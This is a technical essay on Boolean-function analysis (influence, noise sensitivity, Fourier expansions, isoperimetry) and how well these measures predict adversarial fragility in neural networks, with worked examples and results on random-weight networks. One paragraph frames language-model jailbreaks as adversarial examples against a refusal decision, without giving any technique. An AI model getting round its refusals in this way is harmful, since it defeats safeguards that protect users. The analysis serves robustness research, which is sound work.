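# Noise sensitivity and influence as predictors of adversarial fragility in neural networks

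## Influence, noise stability and adversarial examples: the definitions

The analysis of Boolean functions, a branch of mathematics and theoretical computer science, studies functions that take a string of bits and return a single bit. Two of its basic measures describe how the output responds to changes in the input. The influence of a bit is the probability that flipping only that bit changes the output. Noise sensitivity is the probability that the output changes when every bit has the same small, independent chance of flipping. A neural network that sorts binary inputs into two classes is such a function, so researchers can compute both measures for it.

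A small, carefully chosen change to an input can often alter a neural network's output, even when a person would not notice the change or would not care about it. This well-known weakness is called adversarial fragility, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. Influence and noise sensitivity are averages over random inputs and random changes, while an adversary picks a change that works, so it is not obvious that these averages predict what an adversary can achieve.

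*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2014), the field's main textbook, usually writes bits as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1. A Boolean function f maps strings x = (x₁, …, xₙ) of these bits to +1 or −1. For example, f could be a crude spam filter, where xᵢ is −1 if the i-th word on a list occurs in the message and f(x) is −1 if the filter blocks the message. In the definitions below, x is uniformly random, meaning all 2ⁿ strings are equally likely.

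### Influence

Coordinate i is pivotal on an input x if flipping xᵢ, and nothing else, changes the output. Write x^(i) for x with its i-th bit flipped. The influence of the coordinate is the share of inputs on which it is pivotal:

Infᵢ[f] = Pr[f(x) ≠ f(x^(i))]

Influence was introduced by the geneticist Lionel Penrose in 1946 as a way to quantify voting power, and the lawyer John Banzhaf rediscovered it in 1965. Banzhaf sued the board of Nassau County, New York, after proving that its voting rule gave some towns no influence. The rule, which O'Donnell sets as an exercise, gave six blocs 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes and required 58 votes to carry a motion. Any two of the three largest blocs have at least 58 votes, while one of them plus the other three blocs has at most 56. The three largest blocs therefore have influence ½ each, and the other three have influence 0, including the one with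 21 votes.

A function that depends on only a few of its coordinates, as this rule does, is called a junta, and one that depends on a single coordinate is called a dictator.

Adding up the influences gives the total influence:

I[f] = Inf₁[f] + … + Infₙ[f]

Total influence equals the average number of pivotal coordinates per input, which is why many papers call it average sensitivity. It ranges from 0 for a constant function to n for parity, the product of all the bits, where every flip changes the output. A dictator has total influence 1, and the majority function on n bits has about 0.8√n. Some papers divide by n, which gives the share of neighbouring pairs of inputs with different outputs. Ehud Friedgut proved that a function with low total influence is close to a junta.

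### Noise sensitivity and noise stability

Influence concerns one flip at a time. Diakonikolas, Raghavendra and colleagues (2009), in *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions*, contrast this with noise sensitivity, where a random collection of coordinates changes at once. Let y be a copy of x in which each bit has flipped independently with probability δ. Then

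NS_δ[f] = Pr[f(x) ≠ f(y)]

Noise stability expresses the same information as a correlation. With ρ = 1 − 2δ,

Stab_ρ[f] = E[f(x)f(y)] = 1 − 2·NS_δ[f]

where E denotes the average. At ρ = 1 there is no noise, and at ρ = 0 the copy has nothing to do with the original. In the voting picture, NS_δ is the probability that an election comes out differently because machines misrecord each vote with probability δ.

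The noise sensitivity of any Boolean function is at most δ times its total influence. The bound is nearly exact when δ is close to 0, because noise that changes the input then almost always flips only one bit.

Papers use different conventions, so their numbers need converting before they can be compared. Keller and Kindler (2010), in *Quantitative Relation Between Noise Sensitivity and Influences*, replace each bit with a fresh random one with probability ε, which flips a uniform bit with probability ε/2. They also define stability as a covariance, which removes the function's average value.

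Itai Benjamini, Gil Kalai and Oded Schramm were the first to study noise stability explicitly, in 1999. According to the survey *Oded Schramm's contributions to noise sensitivity* (2010), Schramm began studying Boolean functions with statistical mechanics in mind. A central case was percolation, which models a porous material as a grid whose links are each open or closed at random. Whether an open path crosses the grid is a Boolean function of the links, and *Interactions of Computational Complexity Theory and Mathematics* (2017) gives percolation as an example of extreme sensitivity to noise.

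### The Fourier expansion

Both measures become easy to calculate once the function is in the form of a polynomial. Every Boolean function equals exactly one polynomial in which no variable appears squared:

f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S)·x^S

Here S runs over all sets of coordinates, x^S is the product of the bits xᵢ with i in S, and f̂(S) is the Fourier coefficient of S. For each string a, the product of the factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2 over all i is 1 when x = a and 0 at every other string. Multiplying this product by f(a) and summing over all a gives the polynomial.

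Each Fourier coefficient, f̂(S) = E[f(x)·x^S], is the correlation between f and the parity function x^S. The squares of the coefficients sum to 1, so the Fourier weight at degree k, which is the sum of f̂(S)² over the sets S with exactly k members, is the share of f that lies at that degree.

Two formulas connect the coefficients to the measures:

I[f] = Σ_S |S|·f̂(S)²

Stab_ρ[f] = Σ_S ρ^|S|·f̂(S)²

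The first holds because flipping xᵢ reverses the sign of the terms that contain xᵢ and leaves the others unchanged. The influence of i is then the sum of f̂(S)² over the sets containing i, and summing over all i counts each set |S| times. The second holds because the product of a bit and its noisy copy averages ρ. The bits are independent, so the average product for a set S is ρ^|S|, and products of terms from two different sets average to zero. Terms that combine many bits therefore raise the total influence and shrink fastest under noise.

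Mark Karpovsky proposed total influence as a measure of a function's computational complexity in 1976, and Fourier analysis later became a standard tool for proving limits on what small circuits can compute. Noise sensitivity is useful in learning theory because a function with low noise sensitivity has most of its Fourier weight at low degrees. O'Donnell shows that the weight above degree 1/δ is at most three times NS_δ. A learning algorithm can therefore fit a low-degree polynomial and ignore the higher-degree terms. Diakonikolas and colleagues used this approach to learn thresholds of constant-degree polynomials in polynomial time for any fixed error, even when no such function fits the labels perfectly.

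### Three-bit majority, worked through

The majority function on three bits, Maj₃, returns whichever value occurs at least twice. It is also what the Nassau County rule amounts to once the three powerless blocs drop out. Its polynomial is

Maj₃(x) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ½x₁x₂x₃

On the input (1, 1, −1), for instance, this gives ½ + ½ = 1. Each of the four nonzero coefficients has square ¼. Three belong to single bits and one to the triple, so the weight is ¾ at degree 1 and ¼ at degree 3.

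Each bit appears in two of the four terms, so its influence is ¼ + ¼ = ½. This matches the definition, since a voter is pivotal exactly when the other two disagree, which happens for half of the inputs. The total influence is 1·¾ + 3·¼ = 1.5. Counting pivotal bits also gives an average of 1.5, because six of the eight inputs split two to one and have two pivotal bits each, while the two unanimous inputs have none.

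The stability formula gives

Stab_ρ[Maj₃] = ¾ρ + ¼ρ³

If each bit flips with probability δ = 0.1, then ρ = 0.8, the stability is 0.6 + 0.128 = 0.728, and the noise sensitivity is (1 − 0.728)/2 = 0.136. This is close to the upper bound from total influence, 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. The noise sensitivity is an average over inputs that differ widely, since noise at this rate changes the output in 17.2% of trials starting from a split input but only 2.8% of those starting from a unanimous one.

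### Random change and worst-case change

The adversarial distance of an input is the size of the smallest change that alters the classifier's output. For binary inputs, the natural measure of size is the number of flipped bits. Adversarial risk at radius r is the share of inputs whose adversarial distance is at most r. Both quantities concern the worst change within a size limit, whereas corruption robustness is accuracy on inputs altered at random or by natural causes such as sensor noise, blur or bad weather.

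Four functions on three bits are enough to separate the two kinds of measure.

| Function | Total influence | Noise sensitivity at δ = 0.1 | Adversarial risk at radius 1 | Average adversarial distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.75 | 0.068 | 50% | 1.625 |
| Dictator | 1 | 0.100 | 100% | 1 |
| Majority | 1.5 | 0.136 | 75% | 1.25 |
| Parity | 3 | 0.244 | 100% | 1 |

The dictator is less sensitive to noise than majority, yet an adversary can change its output on every input by flipping the one bit it depends on. O'Donnell proves that, for any number of bits n and any ρ strictly between 0 and 1, dictators and their negations have the highest noise stability among functions that return +1 and −1 equally often. The most noise-stable balanced classifiers are therefore as fragile as a classifier can be. Total influence is also a poor measure of this fragility, because it counts how many single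 flips would succeed and an adversary needs only one.

The gap widens with more bits. For the majority of 10,001 bits, random noise that flips 40 bits on average changes the output about 4% of the time, since most of the flips cancel out. An adversary allowed to flip 40 bits chooses them all from the winning side and changes the output on about 58% of inputs.

Definitions of the adversarial quantities also vary. Diochnos (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, compares several for uniformly random bits and finds that they sometimes lead to significantly different bounds. The definitions above require only that the output change, whereas Diochnos favours one that requires the classifier to be wrong on the altered input. The difference matters when the alteration also changes the correct answer. For example, if someone replaces a cat in an image with a dog, a classifier that switches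 from "cat" to "dog" is still correct.

Noise sensitivity differs from corruption robustness because a classifier can give the same wrong answer with and without noise, but both concern perturbations that no adversary chooses. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, observes that a robustness guarantee may need a threat model (a statement of what the adversary may do) that natural shifts in the data do not imply.

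### Images, tokens and refusals

An image can be represented as a bit string by writing each pixel's brightness in binary. But with eight bits per pixel, a single flip can change a pixel's brightness by as much as 128 levels if it hits the first bit, or by only one level if it hits the last. Most work on images therefore keeps pixels as real numbers and measures a change by its overall length or by the largest change to any one pixel.

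For such inputs, the influence of a coordinate becomes the average variance of the output when one redraws that coordinate and holds the others fixed. If the output varies smoothly with the input, influence has another counterpart called geometric influence, which is the average absolute derivative of the output with respect to a coordinate. For Gaussian inputs, Diakonikolas and colleagues form the noisy copy of x by shrinking x slightly and adding fresh Gaussian noise.

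Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of many thousands, so a token has no single opposite value to flip to, as a bit does. One solution is to treat each position in the text as a coordinate and redraw its token at random. Another is to fix a prompt and use one bit per token to mark whether it is kept or removed. This gives a true Boolean function, but it covers only the inputs that can be made by removing tokens from that prompt.

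The output can be a decision instead of a label, with +1 if the model refuses a request and −1 if it complies. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. With this output, a jailbreak is an adversarial example if it rewords the request without changing what is asked. Someone still has to judge which replies count as refusals. Because models usually choose their words partly at random, the same prompt can produce both outcomes, so the output is a probability of refusal.

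The two Fourier formulas rely on independent, unbiased bits. Independent but biased bits have a modified expansion, but some theorems fail for them. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm proved that, for uniform bits, a function whose squared influences sum to nearly zero must be very sensitive to noise. Keller and Kindler point out that this fails when each bit is very rarely 1. Their example is the function that tests whether a sparse random network contains a triangle. Every link has small influence on the answer, yet the answer is stable under noise.

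Pixels and words are not independent. A uniformly random image looks like television static, and a uniformly random string of tokens is gibberish, so an average over such inputs describes cases that hardly any user will submit. Researchers can instead add noise to real data, and the resulting probability is still meaningful. But unlike a noisy copy of uniform bits, a noisy copy of real data is no longer a typical input, and theorems that assume uniform bits no longer apply directly.

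The evidence needs to establish how much we can infer about a network's adversarial distance from its influences and noise sensitivity, measured on realistic inputs, and for which networks these measurements are misleading, as they are for the dictator.

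## What can be proved: when random-noise measures bound worst-case fragility

For uniformly random input bits, short arguments connect total influence and noise sensitivity to adversarial risk. In some of these connections, a more sensitive function is more fragile, as one would expect, but in others it is less fragile. All of them hold for a single neuron with binary inputs and output as well as for a whole network.

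### One flip

The sensitivity of f at an input x, written s(x), is the number of coordinates that are pivotal there. Its average over all inputs is the total influence I[f], and its largest value is the maximum sensitivity, written s. An adversary who may flip one bit succeeds exactly when s(x) is at least 1. If R₁ stands for the adversarial risk at radius 1, then

I[f]/s ≤ R₁ ≤ I[f]

Each vulnerable input, meaning one where a single bit flip can change the output, contributes between 1 and s to the average that defines I[f], and every other input contributes 0. For three-bit majority, the total influence is 1.5 and the maximum sensitivity is 2, so the lower bound on the fraction of vulnerable inputs is 75%, which is exact. For three-bit OR, the bounds are 25% and 75%, and the true fraction is 50%.

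An evaluator would want the upper bound, because it turns a low average into a guarantee of robustness. But it guarantees nothing for most classifiers of interest. O'Donnell notes that if the rarer class makes up a share α of the inputs, the total influence is at least 2α·log₂(1/α). This is at least 1 when α is between ¼ and ½, so the upper bound on R₁ is then 100% or more.

The bound is informative when one class is rare. Suppose a filter blocks a message only if it contains all of 20 particular words. The filter's total influence is about 0.00004, so a single bit flip can change its decision on at most 0.004% of inputs. Diochnos and his co-authors show that a conjunction of k bits, such as this filter, has an average adversarial distance of k/2 + 2⁻ᵏ, which is about 10 flips here.

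But nearly all of those inputs are messages that the filter lets through anyway. A spammer starts from a message that the filter blocks, and removing any one of the 20 words gets it through. More generally, half of the total influence comes from inputs in the rarer class. If that class contains a fraction α of all inputs, its average member therefore has at least log₂(1/α) pivotal coordinates, which is about ten when the class contains one input in a thousand.

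For balanced classifiers, which return the two outputs equally often, low total influence is bad news. Eldan, Kindler and colleagues (2022), in *Isoperimetric Inequalities Made Simpler*, recount a theorem that Grigory Margulis proved in 1974: the product of R₁ and I[f] is at least a constant times the squared variance of the output. Recent work makes the constant explicit. Beltran, Ivanisvili and Madrid (2023), in *On Sharp Isoperimetric Inequalities on the Hypercube*, prove that the average of √s(x) is at least 0.91 for every balanced function. Since √s(x) is zero except on a share R₁ of the inputs, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the square of this average by R₁·I[f]. Therefore

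R₁ ≥ 0.83/I[f]

A balanced classifier can resist single flips on most inputs only if its total influence is high. Resisting them on 90% of inputs requires a total influence of at least 8.3. This is because the two classes have to meet somewhere, and if only a few inputs lie on the boundary, those inputs must have many neighbours in the other class.

Spreading the influence evenly does not avoid this. Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Nathan Linial proved in 1988 that every balanced function has a coordinate with influence of at least a constant times (log n)/n. If all the influences are about that small, the total influence is about log n, and the product bound still allows R₁ to shrink like 1/log n. *Concentration on the Boolean hypercube via pathwise stochastic analysis* (2019) proves the stronger result that, for such functions, the share of inputs one flip from the other class stays above a constant,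 however large n is.

### Noise and larger changes

Suppose random noise changes the output and has flipped at most r bits. The noisy copy is then an adversarial example within distance r. So whenever noise changes the output, either the input has an adversarial distance of at most r or the noise has flipped more than r bits. Writing R_r for the adversarial risk at radius r, this gives

R_r ≥ NS_δ[f] − Pr[more than r of the n bits flip]

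The number of flipped bits averages δn and rarely exceeds that by more than a few times √(δn). High noise sensitivity at rate δ therefore implies fragility at a radius somewhat above δn. With 101 bits and δ = 0.05, noise flips about five bits on average and more than ten only 1.2% of the time. If the noise sensitivity is 0.30, an adversary allowed up to ten flips can change the output on at least 28.8% of inputs.

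This inequality cannot prove that more than half of the inputs are fragile. The formula for noise stability has no negative terms when ρ is positive, so noise sensitivity is at most ½ for any δ up to ½. For parity, one flip changes the output on every input, but the guaranteed fraction is still at most 50%.

The theorem of Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm, which derives noise sensitivity from small influences, seems to offer a way to infer fragility from influences. In Keller and Kindler's quantitative version, noise replaces each bit with a fresh random one with probability ε, and W is a quarter of the sum of squared influences. The covariance between the outputs (coded as 0 and 1) before and after the noise is then at most 20·W^(0.234ε).

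A covariance of this kind is never more than ¼. At ε = 0.1 (δ = 0.05), the bound improves on ¼ only if W is below about 10⁻⁸¹. A balanced function on n bits has W of at least 1/(4n), so such a function would need more than 10⁸⁰ input bits for the bound to help. The theorem describes behavior in the limit, and this version of it gives no usable bound for any actual network.

Fragility does not imply noise sensitivity, so the converse of the noise inequality fails. About 79 million inputs differ from a given 101-bit input in exactly five bits. Noise that flips five bits produces one of these at random, whereas an adversary can search for one that changes the output.

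### Dictator, majority and parity on 101 bits

The mismatch between the averages and fragility, already visible on three bits, is much larger on 101.

| Function | Total influence | Noise sensitivity at δ = 0.05 | Maximum sensitivity | Adversarial risk at radius 1 | Average adversarial distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Majority | 8.04 | 0.14 | 51 | 16% | 4.5 |
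| Parity | 101 | 0.50 | 101 | 100% | 1 |

The dictator's output changes exactly when its one bit flips, so its row follows directly.

For majority on 101 bits, a bit is pivotal when the other 100 split evenly. This happens with probability 0.0796, so the total influence is 101 × 0.0796, or about 8.04. One flip can change the output only on inputs that split 51 to 50, which are 15.8% of all inputs. Each of these has 51 pivotal bits, and 51 × 0.158 again gives about 8.04.

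When the winning side leads by m votes, an adversary must flip (m + 1)/2 of them. The average lead is also 8.04, so the average adversarial distance is about 4.5. As n grows, the noise sensitivity of majority approaches arccos(ρ)/π, a formula that O'Donnell derives from the central limit theorem. At ρ = 0.9 the limit is 0.144, and the value for 101 bits is slightly lower.

Parity changes whenever noise flips an odd number of bits, which happens with probability (1 − 0.9¹⁰¹)/2, about 0.00001 less than ½.

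Majority is by far the most robust of the three functions, but its total influence and noise sensitivity both fall between those of the dictator and parity, so no cutoff on either measure separates it from the two fragile functions. Dividing total influence by maximum sensitivity gives the correct one-flip risk for all three, because each function has the same sensitivity wherever its sensitivity is nonzero. But finding a network's maximum sensitivity requires searching for its worst input, which the averages were meant to avoid.

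Theorems that bound the averages for a whole class of functions have the same weakness. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that every linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, has total influence at most 2√n and noise sensitivity at most a constant times √δ. Dictators and majority are both linear classifiers, so the bounds apply to both.

### The limit on any balanced classifier

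No balanced classifier on 101 uniform bits is more robust than majority. This follows from a theorem in isoperimetry, the study of how small a boundary a set of given size can have. Lawrence Harper proved in 1966 that the sets with the smallest boundary on the cube of n-bit strings are Hamming balls, which contain all strings within a certain number of flips of a centre. Adding everything within r flips of any other set of the same size adds at least as many strings as it does for the ball.

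Diochnos and his co-authors apply this to the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The same argument works for the two classes of a balanced classifier, each of which covers half of the cube. For large n it gives

R_r ≥ 2Φ(2r/√n) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With r = √n/2, an adversary can change the output on at least 68% of inputs, and with r = √n on at least 95%. For 10,000 bits, √n is 100 flips, or 1% of the input.

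For odd n, both classes of the majority function are Hamming balls, so majority meets the limit at every radius. Every balanced classifier on 101 bits therefore has a one-flip risk of at least 16% and an average adversarial distance of at most 4.5 flips. For large n, the highest possible average distance is about 0.4√n flips, or 40 for 10,000 bits.

The original theorem concerns mistakes rather than changed outputs and does not require balance. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of uniform inputs, then for large n an adversary can raise its error rate to 50% by flipping at most 1.17√n bits, and to 99% by flipping at most 2.34√n. For 10,000-bit inputs, these limits are 117 and 234 flips. The result holds for any classifier and any task, but only for uniform inputs. A similar inequality holds for Gaussian inputs.

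For balanced classifiers on uniform bits, nearly all inputs have adversarial examples within √n flips, so there is no point in predicting whether they exist at that radius. A diagnostic could still predict where the average adversarial distance falls between 1 and 0.4√n, how large the risk is at small radii, and which inputs are closest to the boundary. If the noise rate δ is above 1/√n, noise flips more than √n bits on average, and the noise inequality then concerns a radius at which almost every input is already known to be fragile. The useful rates for 10,000 bits are therefore below 1%. On real data, the limit is unknown and has to be measured.

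### Majority with scattered exceptions

Another theorem about majority seems to restore the case for using noise sensitivity to predict robustness. O'Donnell describes the Majority Is Stablest theorem, which he proved with Elchanan Mossel and Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz. Among balanced functions in which every coordinate has small influence, none is noticeably more noise-stable than majority. The small-influence condition rules out dictators, and among the remaining balanced classifiers the most noise-stable is also the most robust. This suggests checking that no single bit has a large influence and then treating low noise sensitivity as a sign of robustness.

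The test fails on a slightly modified majority function. The modification uses a Hamming code, a standard tool for correcting transmission errors. In the 127-bit Hamming code, one string in 128 is a codeword, and every other string is one bit flip from exactly one codeword. The modified function outputs the majority of the 127 bits, except on codewords, where it outputs the opposite.

Every input now has at least one bit whose flip changes the output. If the input is not a codeword, flipping one bit turns it into the neighbouring codeword, which usually reverses the output. If that flip also changes the majority, the output stays the same, but the string then has a 64–63 split, and flipping any of its 63 other pivotal bits changes the output. If the input is a codeword, flipping any bit that preserves the majority changes the output. The adversarial risk at radius 1 therefore rises from 14%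 to 100%.

The modification barely changes the averages. Noise can affect the two functions differently only if the input is a codeword before or after the noise is applied, so the noise sensitivity changes by at most 2/128, or 0.016, at every noise rate. The total influence goes from 9.0 to at most 11, and no bit has an influence above 0.09. The modified function is still balanced, because flipping every bit of a codeword gives another codeword.

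Balance, small individual influences and low noise sensitivity are therefore not enough on their own to prove robustness. These averages would be informative about trained networks only if training tends not to produce scattered exceptions of this kind, which is a question for experiments.

### Friedgut's junta theorem

Friedgut's theorem, in the form that Eldan and colleagues give, shows that low total influence constrains a function's structure. If the total influence is at most A, then for every ε > 0 the function is ε-close to some junta on at most 2^(O(A/ε)) coordinates, meaning that the two give the same output on all but a share ε of the inputs. The O stands for an unspecified constant in the exponent, and the bound grows exponentially in A/ε. If that constant were 1, then A = 2 and ε = 0.1 would allow 2²⁰ coordinates, about a million, and the theorem would place no restriction on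 a function with a 10,000-bit input.

Eldan and colleagues strengthen the theorem by replacing the average of s(x) with the average of s(x)ᵖ, for any fixed p above ½. The exponent must exceed ½ because the majority function is far from every junta, yet its average of √s(x) stays near 1.13 as n grows.

A non-constant classifier that depends on only a few coordinates is fragile. If it is a junta on k coordinates, an adversary can change its output with at most k flips, however long the input is. Most of this fragility carries over to functions that are only close to a junta.

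For a balanced function that is ε-close to a junta on k coordinates, an adversary with k flips succeeds on all but at most a share ε/(½ − ε) of inputs. With ε = 0.05, the adversary succeeds on at least 89% of inputs. To see why, fix all the bits outside the k coordinates. If the function still varies with the k bits, k flips are enough to change its output. If it does not vary, it must disagree with the junta on many settings of the k bits. Because the function is ε-close to the junta, this can happen for only a small share of the settings of the outside bits.

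Closeness to a robust function also does not guarantee robustness, because an adversary can seek out the inputs where the two functions differ. For example, the function that returns −1 on the codewords of the 127-bit Hamming code and +1 everywhere else agrees with a constant function on 127 of every 128 inputs, and its total influence is just under 2. The constant function has no adversarial examples, but for every input to this function, flipping some single bit changes the output.

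### Block sensitivity, certificates and maximum sensitivity

Complexity theorists also measure functions at the worst input instead of averaging over inputs. The block sensitivity of f at x is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of bits such that flipping all the bits in any one group changes the output. A certificate for x is a set of bits whose values determine the output, whatever the other bits are, and the certificate complexity at x is the size of the smallest such set. The block sensitivity and certificate complexity of f as a whole are their largest values over all inputs.

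Suppose a spam filter has a list of 50 two-word phrases made from 100 different words, and blocks a message if it contains both words of any phrase. In a message with none of the words, adding any one word doesn't change the output, so the ordinary sensitivity is 0 and a test that flips one word at a time would find nothing wrong. Adding both words of any phrase does change the output, so the block sensitivity is 50. The smallest certificate also has 50 bits, since it must show that at least one word of each phrase is missing.

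Both measures give upper bounds on the adversarial distance. Each group of bits counted by block sensitivity must be at least as large as the adversarial distance, so the distance is at most n divided by the block sensitivity at that input. For the filter, this bound is 100/50 = 2, which is the exact distance. An adversary can also overwrite part of the input with a certificate for the opposite output, so the distance is at most the size of the smallest such certificate. For the filter, that certificate is the two words of one phrase.

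Small certificates therefore help an attacker. On 101 bits, block sensitivity and certificate complexity are both 1 for the dictator, 51 for majority and 101 for parity, so they rank the three functions in the same misleading order as the averages. Both consider the worst input, but neither measures the size of the smallest change that would flip the output. Block sensitivity counts how many separate changes would flip it, and certificate complexity counts how many bits are needed to settle it.

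Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy asked in 1992 whether a function's block sensitivity is bounded by a fixed power of its maximum sensitivity, s. Hao Huang proved in 2019 that it is, by showing that the degree of the function's polynomial is at most s².

Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, use maximum sensitivity to connect low sensitivity with robustness in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. For noise with correlation ρ between 0 and 1, they prove that

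NS_δ[f] ≤ ½(1 − ρ^(s²))

The bound follows from Huang's theorem, which implies that every term in the noise stability formula has degree at most s². Noise therefore multiplies each term's weight by at least ρ^(s²). At ρ = 0.9, the bound is 0.05 for a dictator, which is exact, and 0.31 for a function with s = 3. For majority on 101 bits, s² is 2,601 and the bound is almost ½, while the true value is 0.14.

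Total influence gives a sharper bound. Because ρᵏ is convex in k, the noise stability is at least ρ raised to the average degree, which is I[f]. The noise sensitivity is therefore at most ½(1 − ρ^(I[f])), which is 0.29 for the same majority function.

Vasudeva and colleagues describe their result as a link between lower sensitivity and better robustness, but it covers only random noise. If a non-constant function has a small maximum sensitivity s, an adversary can always change its output with few flips. When every bit outside one of the highest-degree terms in the function's polynomial is held fixed, the remaining function still contains that term, so it is not constant, and some change to the bits in the term alters the output. The adversary therefore never needs more flips than the degree, which is at most s². For example, a non-constant classifier with a maximum sensitivity of 3 has a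 noise sensitivity of at most 0.31 at this noise rate, but nine well-chosen flips are enough to change its output on any input.

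## Networks with random weights: proofs and simulations before training

Dictators and majorities with scattered exceptions are hand-picked examples, and real networks may rarely resemble them. To learn what is typical, one can draw a network's weights at random, as engineers do before training, and prove what holds for nearly every draw.

### Thirteen chosen flips or 3,300 random ones

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, studied fully connected networks with ReLU activations, in which a neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. All weights and biases are independent Gaussian random variables. The input x is a string of n bits, and the sign of the network's real-valued output φ(x) gives the class of x.

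For wide networks and large n, they proved that the nearest string with a different class is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) flips away. They also proved that flipping bits in random order, never the same bit twice, takes on average at least a constant times n flips to change the class. The theorem doesn't give the constant, but a heuristic argument puts it at ¼ or more, and in simulations it was about 0.33.

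For n = 10,000, the formula gives about 13 flips for an adversary who chooses which bits to change (0.13% of the input), while random flipping takes about 3,300 (a third of the input). Both numbers are large compared with those for a function that assigns each string a class at random, where a differently classified string is one flip away and random flipping takes two flips on average.

The proof relies on the central limit theorem. The output of a wide network is a sum of contributions from many neurons, so over the random draw of weights, the outputs on any two strings are jointly Gaussian (φ is a Gaussian process). Their correlation depends only on the fraction of bits that differ between the strings. For a ReLU network without biases, if y is h flips from x and h is much smaller than n, the correlation is about 1 − 2h/n. Biases can only bring it closer to 1.

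Now scale the outputs to have variance 1, and suppose that φ(x) = z, with z positive.

1. Given φ(x) = z, the output φ(y) is Gaussian with mean close to z and variance about 4h/n. The probability that it is negative is roughly e^(−nz²/(8h)).
2. The number of strings at distance h is roughly e^((h/2) ln n) when h is near √n.
3. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of differently classified strings at distance h. The exponents cancel at h = (z/2)·√(n/ln n). At shorter distances the expected number tends to 0, and at longer ones it grows without limit.
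4. The average of |z| is √(2/π), which turns this distance into √(n/(2π ln n)).

The calculation proves that the nearest such string is at least this far away, but the evidence that it is no farther comes from simulation. The expected number of such strings can be large even if most networks have none, because a few networks could have very many.

The gap has a heuristic explanation. Each random flip changes the output by an amount with variance about 4/n. These changes partly cancel, so h random flips shift the output by about 2√(h/n), which reaches the typical size of φ(x) at h = n/4. An adversary picks the best of n possible flips each time, which changes the output about √(2 ln n) times as much as a typical flip. More importantly, the adversary's flips all push the output in the same direction, so their total effect grows in proportion to h instead of √h.

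In the simulations, each network had two hidden layers of n neurons. For each n, De Palma and colleagues drew 1,000 networks and searched from one random string in each, always flipping the bit that moved the output furthest towards zero. From about 100 bits upwards, the average distance followed the formula, with a coefficient of 0.405 compared with the predicted 0.399. Because a greedy search can miss the nearest string in the other class, they also ran exhaustive searches on strings of up to 150 bits and found similar distances. At 100 bits, the exhaustive search found that 38.3% of strings were one flip from the other class, and the greedy search found 35.8%.

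One could not infer the distance to the boundary from noise sensitivity. The arccos formula for majority also applies here, with ρ replaced by r, the correlation between the network's outputs before and after noise. For a wide network with two hidden layers and no biases, noise at δ = 0.05 gives r = 0.918 and an average noise sensitivity of 0.13, slightly below the 0.144 of a large majority function. But majority on 10,000 bits has an average adversarial distance of 40 flips, three times that of the random network. An adversary can start with the bits that matter most in a random network, whereas all bits matter equally in a majority.

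### The same measurement after training on MNIST

The distance theorem holds for any fixed string, including a real image, as long as the weights are independent of it. Training removes that independence. To see what changes, De Palma and colleagues trained 400 networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits in the MNIST collection, with each image reduced to 784 black or white pixels. The networks averaged 98.8% test accuracy.

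On random strings, the average distance to the boundary stayed close to the 4.33 flips that the formula gives for 784 bits. In 20 trained networks, correctly classified test images were 10.47 flips away on average, and misclassified ones were 2.30 flips away. The average over random strings would therefore have understated the distance for correctly classified images by more than half.

De Palma and colleagues conclude that the √(n/ln n) scaling survives training. But their experiment used only 784-pixel images, so it confirms the formula's value at that length and does not test how the distance to the boundary grows with n. It also covers only chosen flips, not random ones, so the size of the gap between the two after training is unknown. The result cannot hold for every trained network because, as they note, a network trained to return the last bit of its input is always one flip from the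 boundary.

### Sign activations: depth, correlation and stride

The coefficient in the distance formula also depends on the activation function. With tanh, which is smooth and S-shaped, it can shrink exponentially with depth. *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification* (Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist, 2023) analysed a more abrupt activation, the sign function, which makes every neuron a Boolean function.

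One question about networks with random weights is whether a typical one is noise sensitive or noise stable as the number of inputs n grows. A sequence of functions is noise sensitive if, at every fixed flip rate, the covariance between the outputs before and after noise tends to 0 as n grows. It is noise stable if lowering the flip rate can make the probability that the output changes as small as desired for all n at once.

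With random weights, noise sensitivity and noise stability each have a quenched and an annealed version. The quenched version requires the property to hold for nearly every network once its weights are fixed. The annealed version averages over the weights, the input and the noise together. The two versions are equivalent for stability, but annealed sensitivity is a stronger condition than quenched sensitivity. Suppose half of all weight settings give a network that always returns +1 and the other half give one that always returns −1. Within each network, the covariance between the outputs before and after noise is 0, so each network is noise sensitive. Averaging over the weights as well gives a covariance of 1, because the output varies between networks but noise never changes it.

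Suppose two inputs to a fully connected network with independent Gaussian weights differ in a share v of their bits. Each neuron in the next layer then differs with probability (2/π)·arctan √(v/(1−v)), which is about 0.64√v for small v. Because of the square root, small differences grow from layer to layer. Flipping one bit in 10,000 changes on average about 0.6% of the neurons in the first layer, 5% in the second, 14% in the third, 25% in the fourth and 33% in the fifth, and the share approaches one half in deeper layers.

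Jonasson and colleagues proved that these networks are noise sensitive if the depth grows with n. If the depth stays bounded, they are noise stable, provided that the function computing the final output from the last layer is stable. But noise stability only describes the limit as n grows. In a network with five layers and 10,000 inputs, flipping one random input would still change the output of a final sign neuron about 39% of the time.

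They leave open what an adversary who knows the weights could do with few flips, but one of their theorems settles this for deep networks whose final function is odd, meaning that negating its inputs negates its output. In nearly every sufficiently deep network of this kind, about half of the n single flips change the output on any given input. These networks are both highly noise sensitive and extremely fragile. Shallow networks with an odd final function are noise stable, but they are also balanced, so the isoperimetric limit on the cube applies and √n chosen flips change the output on about 95% of inputs.

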